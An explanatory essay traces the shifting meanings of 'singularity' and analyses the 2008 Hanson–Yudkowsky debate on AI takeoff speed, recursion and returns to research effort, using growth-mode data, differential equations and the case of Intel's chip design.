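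In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite in this way, to estimates of the world's population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, the date in their paper's title. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson recalled such models as infamous warnings against taking a formula too literally.

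### How the word changed meaning

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word among futurists, using it to describe a limit on prediction rather than a growth curve. When he tried to extrapolate technology for his stories, he couldn't see past the creation of minds greater than human ones. He called that point in history a singularity because there "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He was comparing it to the center of a black hole, where the equations of physics give infinite values and physicists no longer trust them. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

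In a March 2000 letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal, a programmers' magazine, Yudkowsky traced the history of the word "Singularity". The magazine had described the Singularity as the rapid pace of change and the resulting failure of prediction. Yudkowsky wrote that the word had first referred to functions that go to infinity, then to black holes, then to the limits of prediction, and finally to infinities again. He credited Vinge with its first use in futurism, although the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann spoke of an approaching singularity in human history.

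The term "Singularity" regained its association with infinity in two ways. Some people tried to calculate a date for the Singularity by extending graphs of computing power. Others, including Yudkowsky, asked what would happen if computing speeds doubled every two years and AIs running on those computers took over the research. The AIs' first doubling would take two years, but they would then run twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed.

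Yudkowsky called this speculation half-serious. Hanson had criticized it on the Extropians list in 1998, pointing out that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computers. Yudkowsky answered that it was only an illustration of positive feedback. But people began to use "Singularity" for any graph of the future that went to infinity. His letter mentions a population curve, unrelated to intelligence, that went to infinity in 2029.

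Yudkowsky ended by telling readers that "Singularity" "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of people's predictions. This is close to Vinge's usage, but people don't have to keep to a word's earliest meaning. Yudkowsky's definition also combines two claims, and one could be true without the other.

In September 1997 an Extropian defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also an Extropian, replied that by this definition the singularity would not occur for him if he could make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however fast everything else was changing. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the immensely accelerated change itself.

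A year later Hanson tried to focus the list's discussion by asking exactly what Vinge was claiming. Vinge answered that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the advances it brought would be harder to understand than past ones. He allowed that the change might be sudden or gradual, or might not come at all. He preferred "singularity" to "horizon" because he expected a difference as large as the one between a chimpanzee and a human, or perhaps a goldfish and a human. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

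Yudkowsky summed up the discussion in a parody of the King James Bible, in which "each man saw it as if he himself had invented it". In the parody, the economist, Hanson, expects the Singularity to proceed at a rapid but knowable pace, like all other revolutions, while the "cognitive engineer", Yudkowsky, praises intelligence as the breaker of rules. The two men were still arguing along these lines ten years later.

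### The claims the word carried

In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom separated three claims: that change would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. He asked whether there would have been a singularity if the first two proved true and the third false. He called this "a purely verbal question", but one worth settling so that people would not talk past each other. Infinite growth and Good's intelligence explosion bring the number of claims associated with the word "singularity" to five.

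| Claim | How it could be true without the others |
|---|---|
| Some quantity becomes infinite at a finite date | In a formula, this needs no machines, and the formula gives exact predictions up to that date |
| Growth becomes many times faster | The Industrial Revolution did this with ordinary human minds |
| Something becomes more intelligent than any person | Improvement could be slow and take a century |
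| Machines design better machines in a rapid series | The series could start with simple machines and end below the human level |
| People can't predict what comes next | For most people, one contributor thought, this had already happened with existing technology |

Superintelligence might well cause fast growth and make prediction harder, but that has to be argued for. Bostrom thought people could predict some things about a superintelligence, for example that it would expand into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If its makers succeeded in giving it the goals they intended, someone who knew those goals could predict more. He also saw that if the singularity were completely unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions.

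One Extropian, Damien Sullivan, argued that superhuman accomplishments had arrived long ago. Nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company of ordinary people can build one. On that view, language, money, writing and law had produced the singularity. Someone who expected machines to exceed every human mind could accept Sullivan's facts without calling them a singularity.

### Hanson's growth modes

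Hanson made the claim about speed precise. In June 1998, he told the Extropians in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the world economy's history looked like a sequence of exponential growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He thought the economy might enter a faster mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper on the subject used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Nobody recorded production for most of that time, so Hanson relied mainly on a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. Population is a rough guide to production because people lived near subsistence for most of history. Hanson then compared several curves with the data.

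| Model | Doubling times, in years | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Three modes, with adjustable transitions | Hunting 224,000; farming 909; industry 6.3 | 1.7% |
| Four modes, added together | Hunting 230,000; farming 860; an unnamed mode 58; industry 15 | 1.8% |
| Hyperbola | None (infinite in 2004) | 10% |

The doubling time of 6.3 years in Hanson's preferred model is much shorter than the 15 years the economy was taking to double. In that model, the shift from farming to industry is so gradual that industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. In both of his models, growth is exponential before and after each transition and never becomes infinite. His "singularities" are therefore not mathematical singularities, and he had rejected the curve that has one.

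The difference in errors makes the hyperbola look worse than it is, because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The data are also very uncertain. In a comment on a later review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a researcher who had built an elaborate model of the same history warned that if you don't specify what kinds of error you expect, every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline. The researcher concluded that with data this bad, advanced mathematics might give no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

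Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would speed up growth about as much as an earlier one had. His preferred model gave a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which he called remarkably precise. The four-mode model, which fits the data almost as well, gave a range from about 18 days to four years. The precision came from his choice of model and from having only two or three past transitions to average.

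In June 2008 Hanson presented the idea to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and gave sudden jumps in the growth rate as examples. He used rounder doubling times of 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. Another jump of between 60-fold and 250-fold, he wrote, would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Starting from 15 years, such a jump would instead give three weeks to three months. His figures fit better with the 6.3 years in the earlier paper.

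Hanson thought machines might cause the next jump without being more intelligent than people. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so the main shortage in the economy is labor. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would remove that shortage if factories could produce them quickly and cheaply. He expected such machines to be detailed computer copies of human brains. Someone could accept this forecast and still reject Good's intelligence explosion.

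### Analogies, hammers and hemlock

Yudkowsky objected later that month that Hanson was giving one forecast for very different innovations. Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but a month seemed far too slow for an AI that could rewrite its own code. In the reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson explained that his estimate was unconditional because he didn't know which innovation would come next, and he agreed that different ones could bring different rates. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the innovation were known to be a self-improving AI.

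This went back to an argument about analogy in September 1998, when Hanson asked Yudkowsky where he got his estimates, if not by analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that nature contained no self-enhancing intelligences and that "this is not a time for analogic reasoning". But he still used other past cases in the same message, citing the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the history of AI programs and the effects of the printing press.

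By 2008 Yudkowsky had a more careful position. *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue he wrote that year, has a character explain that if you have seen many people sleep for eight hours, you can expect the same of the next person, but you should be less sure about a cat. Yudkowsky thought an AI differed from earlier inventions at least as much as a cat differs from a person. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, which had always been the work of engineers whose brains ran at the same speed. He expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over the work, though he wouldn't say by how much.

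He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson gave that a probability between a quarter and a half, which meant "only one or two bits of surprise". Hanson was less committed to the pattern than Yudkowsky's criticism implied.

On 19 November Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy". An abstraction, he wrote, emphasizes some details of a thing and ignores others, so different questions need different abstractions. You need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and color to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask might share that texture and color, which would help with decorating but not with estimating the weight of a toolbox. Hanson argued that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the question, and so rejected the idea that his comparisons were shallow and Yudkowsky's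 deep. He claimed that abstractions from studies of innovation and growth suited the creation of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrival of humans, farming and industry were similar in the relevant ways.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, arguing that an abstraction is never neutral, because using one means treating certain things as alike when making predictions. He wrote that to use "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your ...".

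Yudkowsky wanted to know how Hanson had chosen the group. You can predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock because other people who drank it have died, or because you know how a chemical in hemlock acts on the junctions between nerves and muscles, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought that forecasts about AI needed the second kind of reasoning, and he found the same need in Hanson's example of a hammer. Hanson had said that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long is a nuisance to carry despite having little of either. You notice that shape matters when you imagine putting the pin in the toolbox.

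The pin example shows that a list of relevant features depends on some idea of causes. This was a weaker point against Hanson than Yudkowsky supposed, because growth economists have causal theories too. Hanson explains in his article that growth slows as innovators exhaust the easy ideas and speeds up as a larger economy lets people explore more ideas. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whose account of the causes to trust.

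Hanson defended growth economics by pointing out that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing its concepts on systems whose capacity depends on what they know. He thought a self-improving AI would be another such system. But the researchers had tested the concepts on economies made up of people, so the concepts' success there leaves open whether they also apply to a single machine that redesigns itself.

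Yudkowsky's concepts had no comparable record. One reader of *Whence Your Abstractions?* granted that Hanson's idea of a singularity might be very broad, but told Yudkowsky that the same was true of his "Optimization Process". The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky's term covered natural selection, human engineers and future AIs, which differ at least as much as farming and industry do. If grouping different things under one word nearly settles an argument, his choice of term had nearly settled his argument too. He could reply that he had grouped them by what they do, since they all search for designs that meet some standard, but Hanson had done the same with his cases, which all raise growth rates.

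Hanson had tried in June to test Yudkowsky's scheme against history. As Hanson understood it, the scheme ranked the arrival of human minds far above farming and industry, so growth should have jumped much more with the first than with the other two. But the three jumps seemed to be about the same size. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted in November, Yudkowsky conceded that farming was a watershed, but mainly because it led to trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He may well have been right, in which case Hanson's figures for output don't refute his ranking. But nobody had figures for useful thought, so the ranking remained untested.

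### The disagreement without the word

The 2013 book of the debate replaced the word "Singularity" in some places, which partly tests whether the arguments depended on it. In the original post, Yudkowsky mocked the attitude "I expect this Singularity to resemble past Singularities." The book changes the nouns in that sentence to "Transition" and "Transitions", and changes "Singularity" to "Intelligence Explosion" in the title of his June post. The arguments are as strong or weak as before. Hanson could still say that the growth rate had jumped three times and might jump again, and Yudkowsky could still object to treating those jumps as guides to AI.

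Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) almost entirely avoided the word "singularity", because people had used it in so many senses and it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopia. Bostrom reported Hanson's doubling times but relied little on them, and thought there were better reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously than curves fitted to past growth.

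Even without the word "singularity", Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about which past events are evidence. In their 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky counted two earlier cases of something taking over the world, the first self-copying molecule and the human brain, and explicitly left out farming and industry. Hanson relied on the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The choice matters because the winners' share of the gains differed greatly between these events.

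| Event | Who gained | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| First life | The descendants of one form, which left no trace of any other | Yudkowsky |
| Humans | One species, at the expense of its relatives | Both |
| Farming | Many groups, though farmers displaced hunters | Hanson |
| Industry | A still wider range of people | Hanson |

If you look only at the older events, you would expect one AI project to overtake everyone else, but giving more weight to the recent ones would lead you to expect its rivals to keep up or share in the gains. Hanson acknowledged that our form of life had eliminated all others. He attributed the change since then mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, partly because they share more standards. He thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought that Yudkowsky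 put the chance above 10%.

Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a group of past cases and insists that the future will be like them. His examples were Metzger's natural selection and Hanson's farming and industry. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson answered that he was offering a weak starting estimate, not a law of history. He argued that dozens of factors in growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. He therefore thought one more new factor, such as an AI's ability to change its own design, was unlikely to cause another jump unless there was a special reason to expect one.

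Yudkowsky believed he had such a reason, since none of those earlier factors let a mind redesign itself. His explanation depended on how much each improvement would help with the next. Whether one project could then keep its lead also depended on how easily others could copy its discoveries. Neither a growth curve nor a definition of optimization could show how easy that copying would be.

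## What "recursion" meant in the 2008 debate

Yudkowsky used "recursion", a term he took from computer science, to mean a mind redesigning itself. Hanson asked him several times what he meant by it, and the answers Yudkowsky gave over about ten days in November and December 2008 were not all consistent. Part of the argument that followed was only about what the word meant. The rest was about how much each improvement speeds up the next one, and a former Intel employee had some evidence on that question.

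### Recursion in a computer program

A recursive procedure solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of the same problem. The usual example is the factorial of n, written n!, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n:

factorial(n) = 1 if n is 0; otherwise n × factorial(n − 1)

To compute 4!, the procedure first computes 3!, which requires 2!, and so on down to 0!, whose value, 1, is written into the procedure. It then multiplies back up through 1, 2 and 6 to 24. This works because the number shrinks with every call until it reaches 0, the one case the procedure handles without calling itself. Without that case, the procedure would keep calling itself until the computer ran out of memory.

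Recursive self-improvement doesn't require the problem to get smaller at each step or the process to stop. Each version of an AI may face a harder design problem than the last. The factorial procedure also stays the same however often it runs, whereas a self-improving AI is supposed to change. Self-improvement is closer to what mathematicians call a recurrence, a rule that computes each number in a sequence from the one before, as when a bank balance grows by 5% a year. Some recurrences level off and others grow forever, so calling a process recursive in this sense doesn't tell you which it will do.

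In 2008, Hanson had trouble finding out what Yudkowsky meant by "recursion". The word's different meaning in programming caused little of this trouble, since Hanson had programmed for a living and never took Yudkowsky to mean a procedure that calls itself, like factorial.

### A compiler, EURISKO and a mouse

In "...Recursion, Magic", a post from late November, Yudkowsky listed recursion among his reasons to expect sudden jumps in an AI's abilities. He began with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Running such a compiler on its own code normally helps only once, because the faster compiler still produces the same output.

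But suppose the compiler never has time to try every possible speedup. If it makes itself 20% faster, it can try more of them in the same time, and the next version is 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total speedup never gets past 25%, because each gain is only a fifth of the one before.

Yudkowsky described such cases using k, the nuclear physicists' symbol for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died out. The compiler's k is 0.2. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because an AI has to invent a new improvement each time.

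Yudkowsky's next example was EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to design things, including a fleet that won a war-game championship. It also had rules for changing its rules, and could apply these to themselves. Yudkowsky thought this made EURISKO more recursive than human beings or natural selection. But it ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat's help.

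Yudkowsky then turned to Engelbart, whose team had built computer tools for building better computer tools but had not overtaken anyone. The reason, in his view, was that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough." He thought things might have gone differently if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Yudkowsky used "recursive" in two senses. He considered EURISKO very recursive because it could change even the rules it used to change itself. He considered Engelbart's tools not recursive enough because they did too little to help people make better tools. He thought the two senses went together, since a change to the mind itself affects everything the mind does. But his own example, EURISKO, shows that a program can make deep changes to itself and still gain few further improvements from them.

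In the comments, Hanson doubted that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950, a figure Yudkowsky had used. He also pointed out that many innovations had let people deliberately change things they previously had to accept, and that each had made other kinds of growth easier. He asked why only changes to "our mental architecture" should be called recursive.

Yudkowsky replied that he was interested only in improvements that people could reinvest in making still better tools. He considered office work mostly irrelevant to that. Some programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

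### What Engelbart's tools could speed up

Yudkowsky expanded on this on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart had praised the ability to cut and paste text. Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is fighting the typewriter. A tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would then yield only a 2% gain. Yudkowsky argued that the hard part is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which the brain does in ways a word processor can't improve.

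A small group gets most of its technology from other people. If it produces 1% of the progress it relies on, and a new tool makes its members 50% more productive, that progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Engelbart could not have made Intel's chips improve faster by giving his own staff better software.

Yudkowsky made up these figures to illustrate the argument, and he admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart. His explanation is still plausible. It is close to Hanson's point about large communities of toolmakers, because Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart lost to the far larger number of people working on computers elsewhere. The two men disagreed about what would happen if the tool were itself a mind that could do those people's work. Engelbart's failure is poor evidence on that question, because he had no such tool.

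### Hanson asks for a definition

On 1 December Yudkowsky described recursion as what happens when you ask an AI to redesign its own thinking. For example, a programmer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This looks like an ordinary programming job, but if the AI's own memory uses the old method, the AI can install the new one in itself. People can invent science and teach it to each other, but they can't rewrite their neural circuits.

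Some people told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself recursively. He answered that farming and rewriting your own source code are different things, and that you have to accept this before you can argue about whether they have similar effects. That is reasonable, but Hanson could accept the distinction without changing his forecast.

Three days later Hanson asked for a precise definition. He had understood "recursion" to mean that one kind of growth makes other kinds easier. In comments the two later reprinted, Yudkowsky defined it as a new feedback loop from the final output of a chain of optimizations to the design of an optimization process near the start of the chain. With this loop, minds rather than evolution would make new minds.

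Hanson replied that his own examples had new feedback loops too. Better transportation lets people trade over longer distances, so the economy can support more specialists. Some of these specialists improve transportation further.

Whether this example fits Yudkowsky's definition depends on what you count as the start of the chain. Better vehicles change the designer if the designer is the whole economy, but not if it is the engineers' brains.

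### The friend with a bond

Yudkowsky tried again on 5 December in "Sustained Strong Recursion", with a story about a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend urges him to take advantage of compound interest. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 too, and says he is now benefiting from recursion because he has used his earnings to increase his earnings.

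He has done so only once. His total earnings after ten years will be $1,005,000 instead of $1,000,000. To get compound growth, he would have to reinvest the interest, then the interest on that, and so on. Yudkowsky's test was to imagine the man finding $10,000. If he buys a $100 bond every year whatever happens, the windfall makes no lasting difference to his income. If he always invests half of any money he finds, he will earn more every year from then on.

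Feedback can therefore be weak or strong. In one version of the story, the man has $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so his holdings grow by 4% a year and double in about 17 years. If he reinvested only 0.1% of the interest, doubling would take about 14,000 years. Yudkowsky accepted that even feedback this weak would be recursion, but any stronger kind would easily produce much faster growth.

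Hanson was not satisfied. He wrote that if "recursive" means accelerating growth, it is an open question whether any particular scenario is recursive. If it instead means a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, it is an open question whether growth accelerates, because in many such loops it doesn't.

Yudkowsky rejected both meanings. Adding a recursion, he said, means taking a formula in which some quantity y depends on time and making its growth depend on y itself:

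y = F(t) becomes dy/dt = F(y)

Here F is whatever rule describes the original growth. If a man receives interest of m dollars a year and spends it, the total he has received after t years is y = mt, a straight line. If he reinvests it, the formula becomes dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. Yudkowsky had introduced this substitution on 1 December, but warned that he did not think equations like it could really describe a self-improving AI.

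Hanson asked how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough" when you either make the substitution or you don't. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart lacked "a strong, sustained recursion", because his inventions did not speed up his engineering enough to produce more inventions that sped it up further.

Hanson was right that the substitution does not come in degrees, but the equations it produces can differ in degree. The man who reinvests 80% of his interest and the man who reinvests 0.1% both follow *dy/dt = ay*, with *a* equal to 0.04 for one and 0.00005 for the other. Yudkowsky could have said that *a* was too small in Engelbart's case, which would have been a claim about Engelbart's tools that someone could investigate.

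### Working out the equations

Yudkowsky's main example was a chip company whose engineers are uploads, computer copies of human brains, running on the chips that they design. He said it was not the least bit realistic. Let t be calendar time and y the time that the engineers have experienced. Suppose chip speed has been growing as eᵗ. Yudkowsky thought that progress really depends on how long engineers have worked, not on how often the Earth has gone around the Sun, so with uploads the speed should be eʸ. Because the engineers live at the speed of their chips, dy/dt = eʸ. If y starts at 0, the solution is

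y = −ln(1 − t)

which becomes infinite at t = 1. The table compares these engineers with uploads who live on the same chips but leave the design work to ordinary people, so that chip speed still depends on the calendar and dy/dt = eᵗ.

| Calendar time t | Time experienced if ordinary people design the chips | Time experienced if the uploads design them | Chip speed if the uploads design them |
|---|---|---|---|
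| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.46 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.69 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.72 | infinite | infinite |

If speeds double with every 18 months of work, one unit of time is about 26 months. Yudkowsky's summary starts with a doubling in 18 months and halves the time for each later one, for a total of 36 months. That total is too long, because the engineers also speed up during each doubling.

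He did not expect infinite speeds, and he also considered the case where ordinary engineers would get stuck for ten years. Uploaded engineers would be stuck for ten years of their own time, but if they were running 256 times as fast as people by then, everyone else would wait about two weeks.

A different F gives a very different result. If F is a square root, y has to quadruple before growth doubles. The equation is dy/dt = √y, and if y starts just above zero, the solution is very nearly

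y = t²/4

This grows forever but is finite at every date. It also shows that "accelerating growth" is ambiguous. At t = 10, y is 25 and is growing by 5 per unit of time, or 20%. At t = 100, it is 2,500 and growing by 50, or 2%. So growth is speeding up in absolute terms but slowing down as a percentage, which is how economists usually measure it.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that recursion does not always lead to explosive growth, and the square root shows he was right. But he added that with sublinear returns, where output rises less than proportionally with input, the "recursified" version will be slower than the original. The square root is sublinear, so we can use it to test this claim. Without recursion, dy/dt = √t, which gives y = (2/3)t^1.5.

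| t | Without recursion, dy/dt = √t | With recursion, dy/dt = √y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 9 | 18 | 20.25 |
| 100 | 667 | 2,500 |

The recursive version starts behind, takes the lead at about t = 7, and is nearly four times as large by t = 100. The gap is much larger if you apply Yudkowsky's rule literally and compare it with y = √t, which is only 10 at that point.

Recursion slows growth when y stays smaller than t, which happens permanently if, for example, F never rises above one half. If the uploaded engineers start at human speed and their chips never get slower, they always experience at least as much time as passes on the calendar. Working on their own chips therefore can't slow them down, even if returns are sublinear.

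Yudkowsky's substitution has another flaw, which may have added to the confusion. In the bond example, F is the total interest received so far, but in the chip example it is a rate, the speed at which the engineers live. The difference is easy to miss with an exponential because eᵗ is its own rate of growth. But if F in the bond example were the rate at which the man receives interest, it would be the constant m, and replacing t with y would change nothing. Hanson described the substitution as "adding one more power to the derivative", and Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure what that meant. That fairly describes the bond, where dy/dt = m becomes dy/dt = my, but not the chips.

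### The meanings side by side

Hanson then complained that Yudkowsky's discussion of Intel, which contained no differential equations, seemed to go back to a loop in which X and Y help each other grow. Yudkowsky responded that recursion is a way in which one version of a system differs from another, not something true or false of a given system. In Intel's case, he wanted to know whether having much more or much less computing power would change the company's progress tremendously or only slightly.

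| What "recursion" could mean | Who proposed it | Must growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| A mind rewrites the methods it thinks with | Yudkowsky | No, since EURISKO came to a halt |
| Several factors help each other grow | Hanson, as his reading of Yudkowsky | No |
| Growth accelerates | Hanson, as another possible reading | Yes, by definition |
| dy/dt = F(y) replaces y = F(t) | Yudkowsky | No, it depends on F |
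| One version of a system has feedback that another lacks | Yudkowsky | No, it depends on how strong the feedback is |

The dispute over whether "recursion" covers transportation or only minds that rewrite themselves is about the word's definition. Under either definition, Hanson could still have asked why such minds should grow faster than economies do, and Yudkowsky could still have argued that rewriting a mind has much larger effects than transportation does.

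Yudkowsky and Hanson even agreed on much of the substance. Yudkowsky wrote that most AIs would not take off, and Hanson wrote that he was "not saying nothing ever explodes". On 7 December Hanson explained his doubt in ordinary terms. He argued that factors that help one another grow usually produce steady exponential growth, so an AI would take off only if its loop were much stronger than everything working against it. He had also told Yudkowsky that he didn't know where to draw the line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. Yudkowsky had no answer, but you can measure an influence's strength without drawing that line.

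### How much Intel depended on its own chips

In his post, Yudkowsky cast Tim Tyler as what he called a straw man, who keeps insisting that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. To test this, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that not much would change, and that computing power would double every 19 or 17 months, respectively, instead of every 18. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

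Tyler replied that he had not said this but was happy to defend the idea that each generation of technology speeds up progress towards the next. He thought Yudkowsky was looking for the feedback in the wrong place, because Intel's chips also help people elsewhere write software and design other computer parts, which Intel then uses. That is a good objection to a test that changes only the computers inside Intel. If everyone had to go back to computers from 1998, the effect on chip design would surely be larger.

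Jed Harris, whom Hanson later called a chip expert, had worked at Intel, including two years with the engineers who develop its manufacturing processes. He said that more computing power led to faster progress, and that the effect was probably close to linear and not small. Engineers had to simulate the physics of each new generation of chips, because circuits behave differently when they shrink. Yudkowsky had expected Intel to make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Harris answered that it was hard to write software that divides such work efficiently among many processors. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had not realized that Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

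When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Harris estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He did not conclude that Moore's law would speed up that much, because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and he conservatively assumed that better computers would not speed up process development at all. He expected Intel to use the extra computing power to try more radical designs. His evidence therefore counts strongly against Yudkowsky's view that computers made little difference to Intel's engineers, but less clearly against the guess of 17 or 19 months, since Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors.

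Harris also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. This suggests that Intel needed better computers just to maintain its pace. In that case, taking computers away could slow Intel far more than better ones would speed it up.

In another reader's example, each year of progress takes 11 months of human work and one month of simulation on the best available computers, and the two cannot overlap.

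| Change | Time for the same progress |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Computers 100 times faster | About 11 months |
| Computers 100 times slower | 111 months |
| Human work becomes almost instantaneous | About 1 month |

Yudkowsky's two questions about Intel would then have opposite answers. Computers from the future would hardly help, while computers from the past would be a disaster unless Intel could make up for them by buying more. If very fast AIs replaced the engineers but had to wait for the same simulations, progress would be 12 times as fast. The reader pointed out that this would be quick, but not the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind. For that, the AIs would have to speed up the simulations too, or design chips without them.

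## Returns to research effort, the question behind "recursion"

By the end of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed much of their argument about "recursion" to how much each improvement in an AI would help with the next. Later writers turned this into a quantity that people can try to estimate, the returns to research effort. Recent estimates fall on both sides of the threshold between accelerating and slowing growth.

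### Yudkowsky's report of 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its computing power and methods of thinking to produce more computing power, faster computers or better methods, which let it do more thinking. The return is how much extra thinking it gets for what it put in.

He reused k, the reactor figure from his 2008 analogy, to describe three possible futures.

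| k | Argument for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1, the "fizzle" | Most hard searches need exponentially more computing power for each further gain | Millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one |
| Slightly above 1, the "combustion" | A world full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries has grown roughly exponentially | AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy |
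| Far above 1, the "explosion" | People could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, but an AI could | One AI improves itself very quickly |

Yudkowsky attributed the middle view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each round takes. In the Chicago reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k but no late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Similarly, an AI that could improve its own software immediately would grow much faster than one that had to wait for a new chip factory, even if each round brought the same gain.

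Both sides cited human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence for opposite conclusions, so Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down a formula for the returns it assumed. Others could then check whether a view contradicted what had already happened. His own report mostly argued informally and left the formulas as an open problem.

In the LessWrong discussion under *New report*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the report, one reader noticed that a sum of logarithms in the argument for the fizzle did not converge. The reader was also unsure what units "cognitive work" was measured in. The September 2013 version has a formula that does converge. An AI that invests an amount of work w gets back log(w), and if it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on.

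The formula still has a problem with units. Suppose the work, w, is 1,000 hours. Its natural logarithm is 6.9, so reinvesting the gain adds 0.7% to the work. The same work is 60,000 minutes, whose logarithm is 11, so reinvesting adds only 0.02%. The choice of unit can't change how fast an AI improves, so the formula needs a natural unit of thinking, which nobody had.

It was also unclear how many ordinary thinkers equal one very good one. The report mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of players from around the world. In the discussion, Yudkowsky guessed that teams of up to five people work almost five times as well as one person, but that returns become extremely poor with hundreds or thousands. Someone explained that a new member of a team of 5,000 would mostly consider moves others had already examined, although computers are better at dividing up such a search.

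### Three kinds of growth

The simplest model of an AI that improves itself is

dA/dt = A^φ

where A is the AI's ability and the exponent φ determines how much a more able AI speeds up further progress. The table shows how long each doubling takes if A starts at 1.

| φ | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.34 | Every doubling takes longer than the last |
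| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.21 | A becomes infinite at t = 2 |

All three kinds of growth are "recursive", so the prediction depends on φ.

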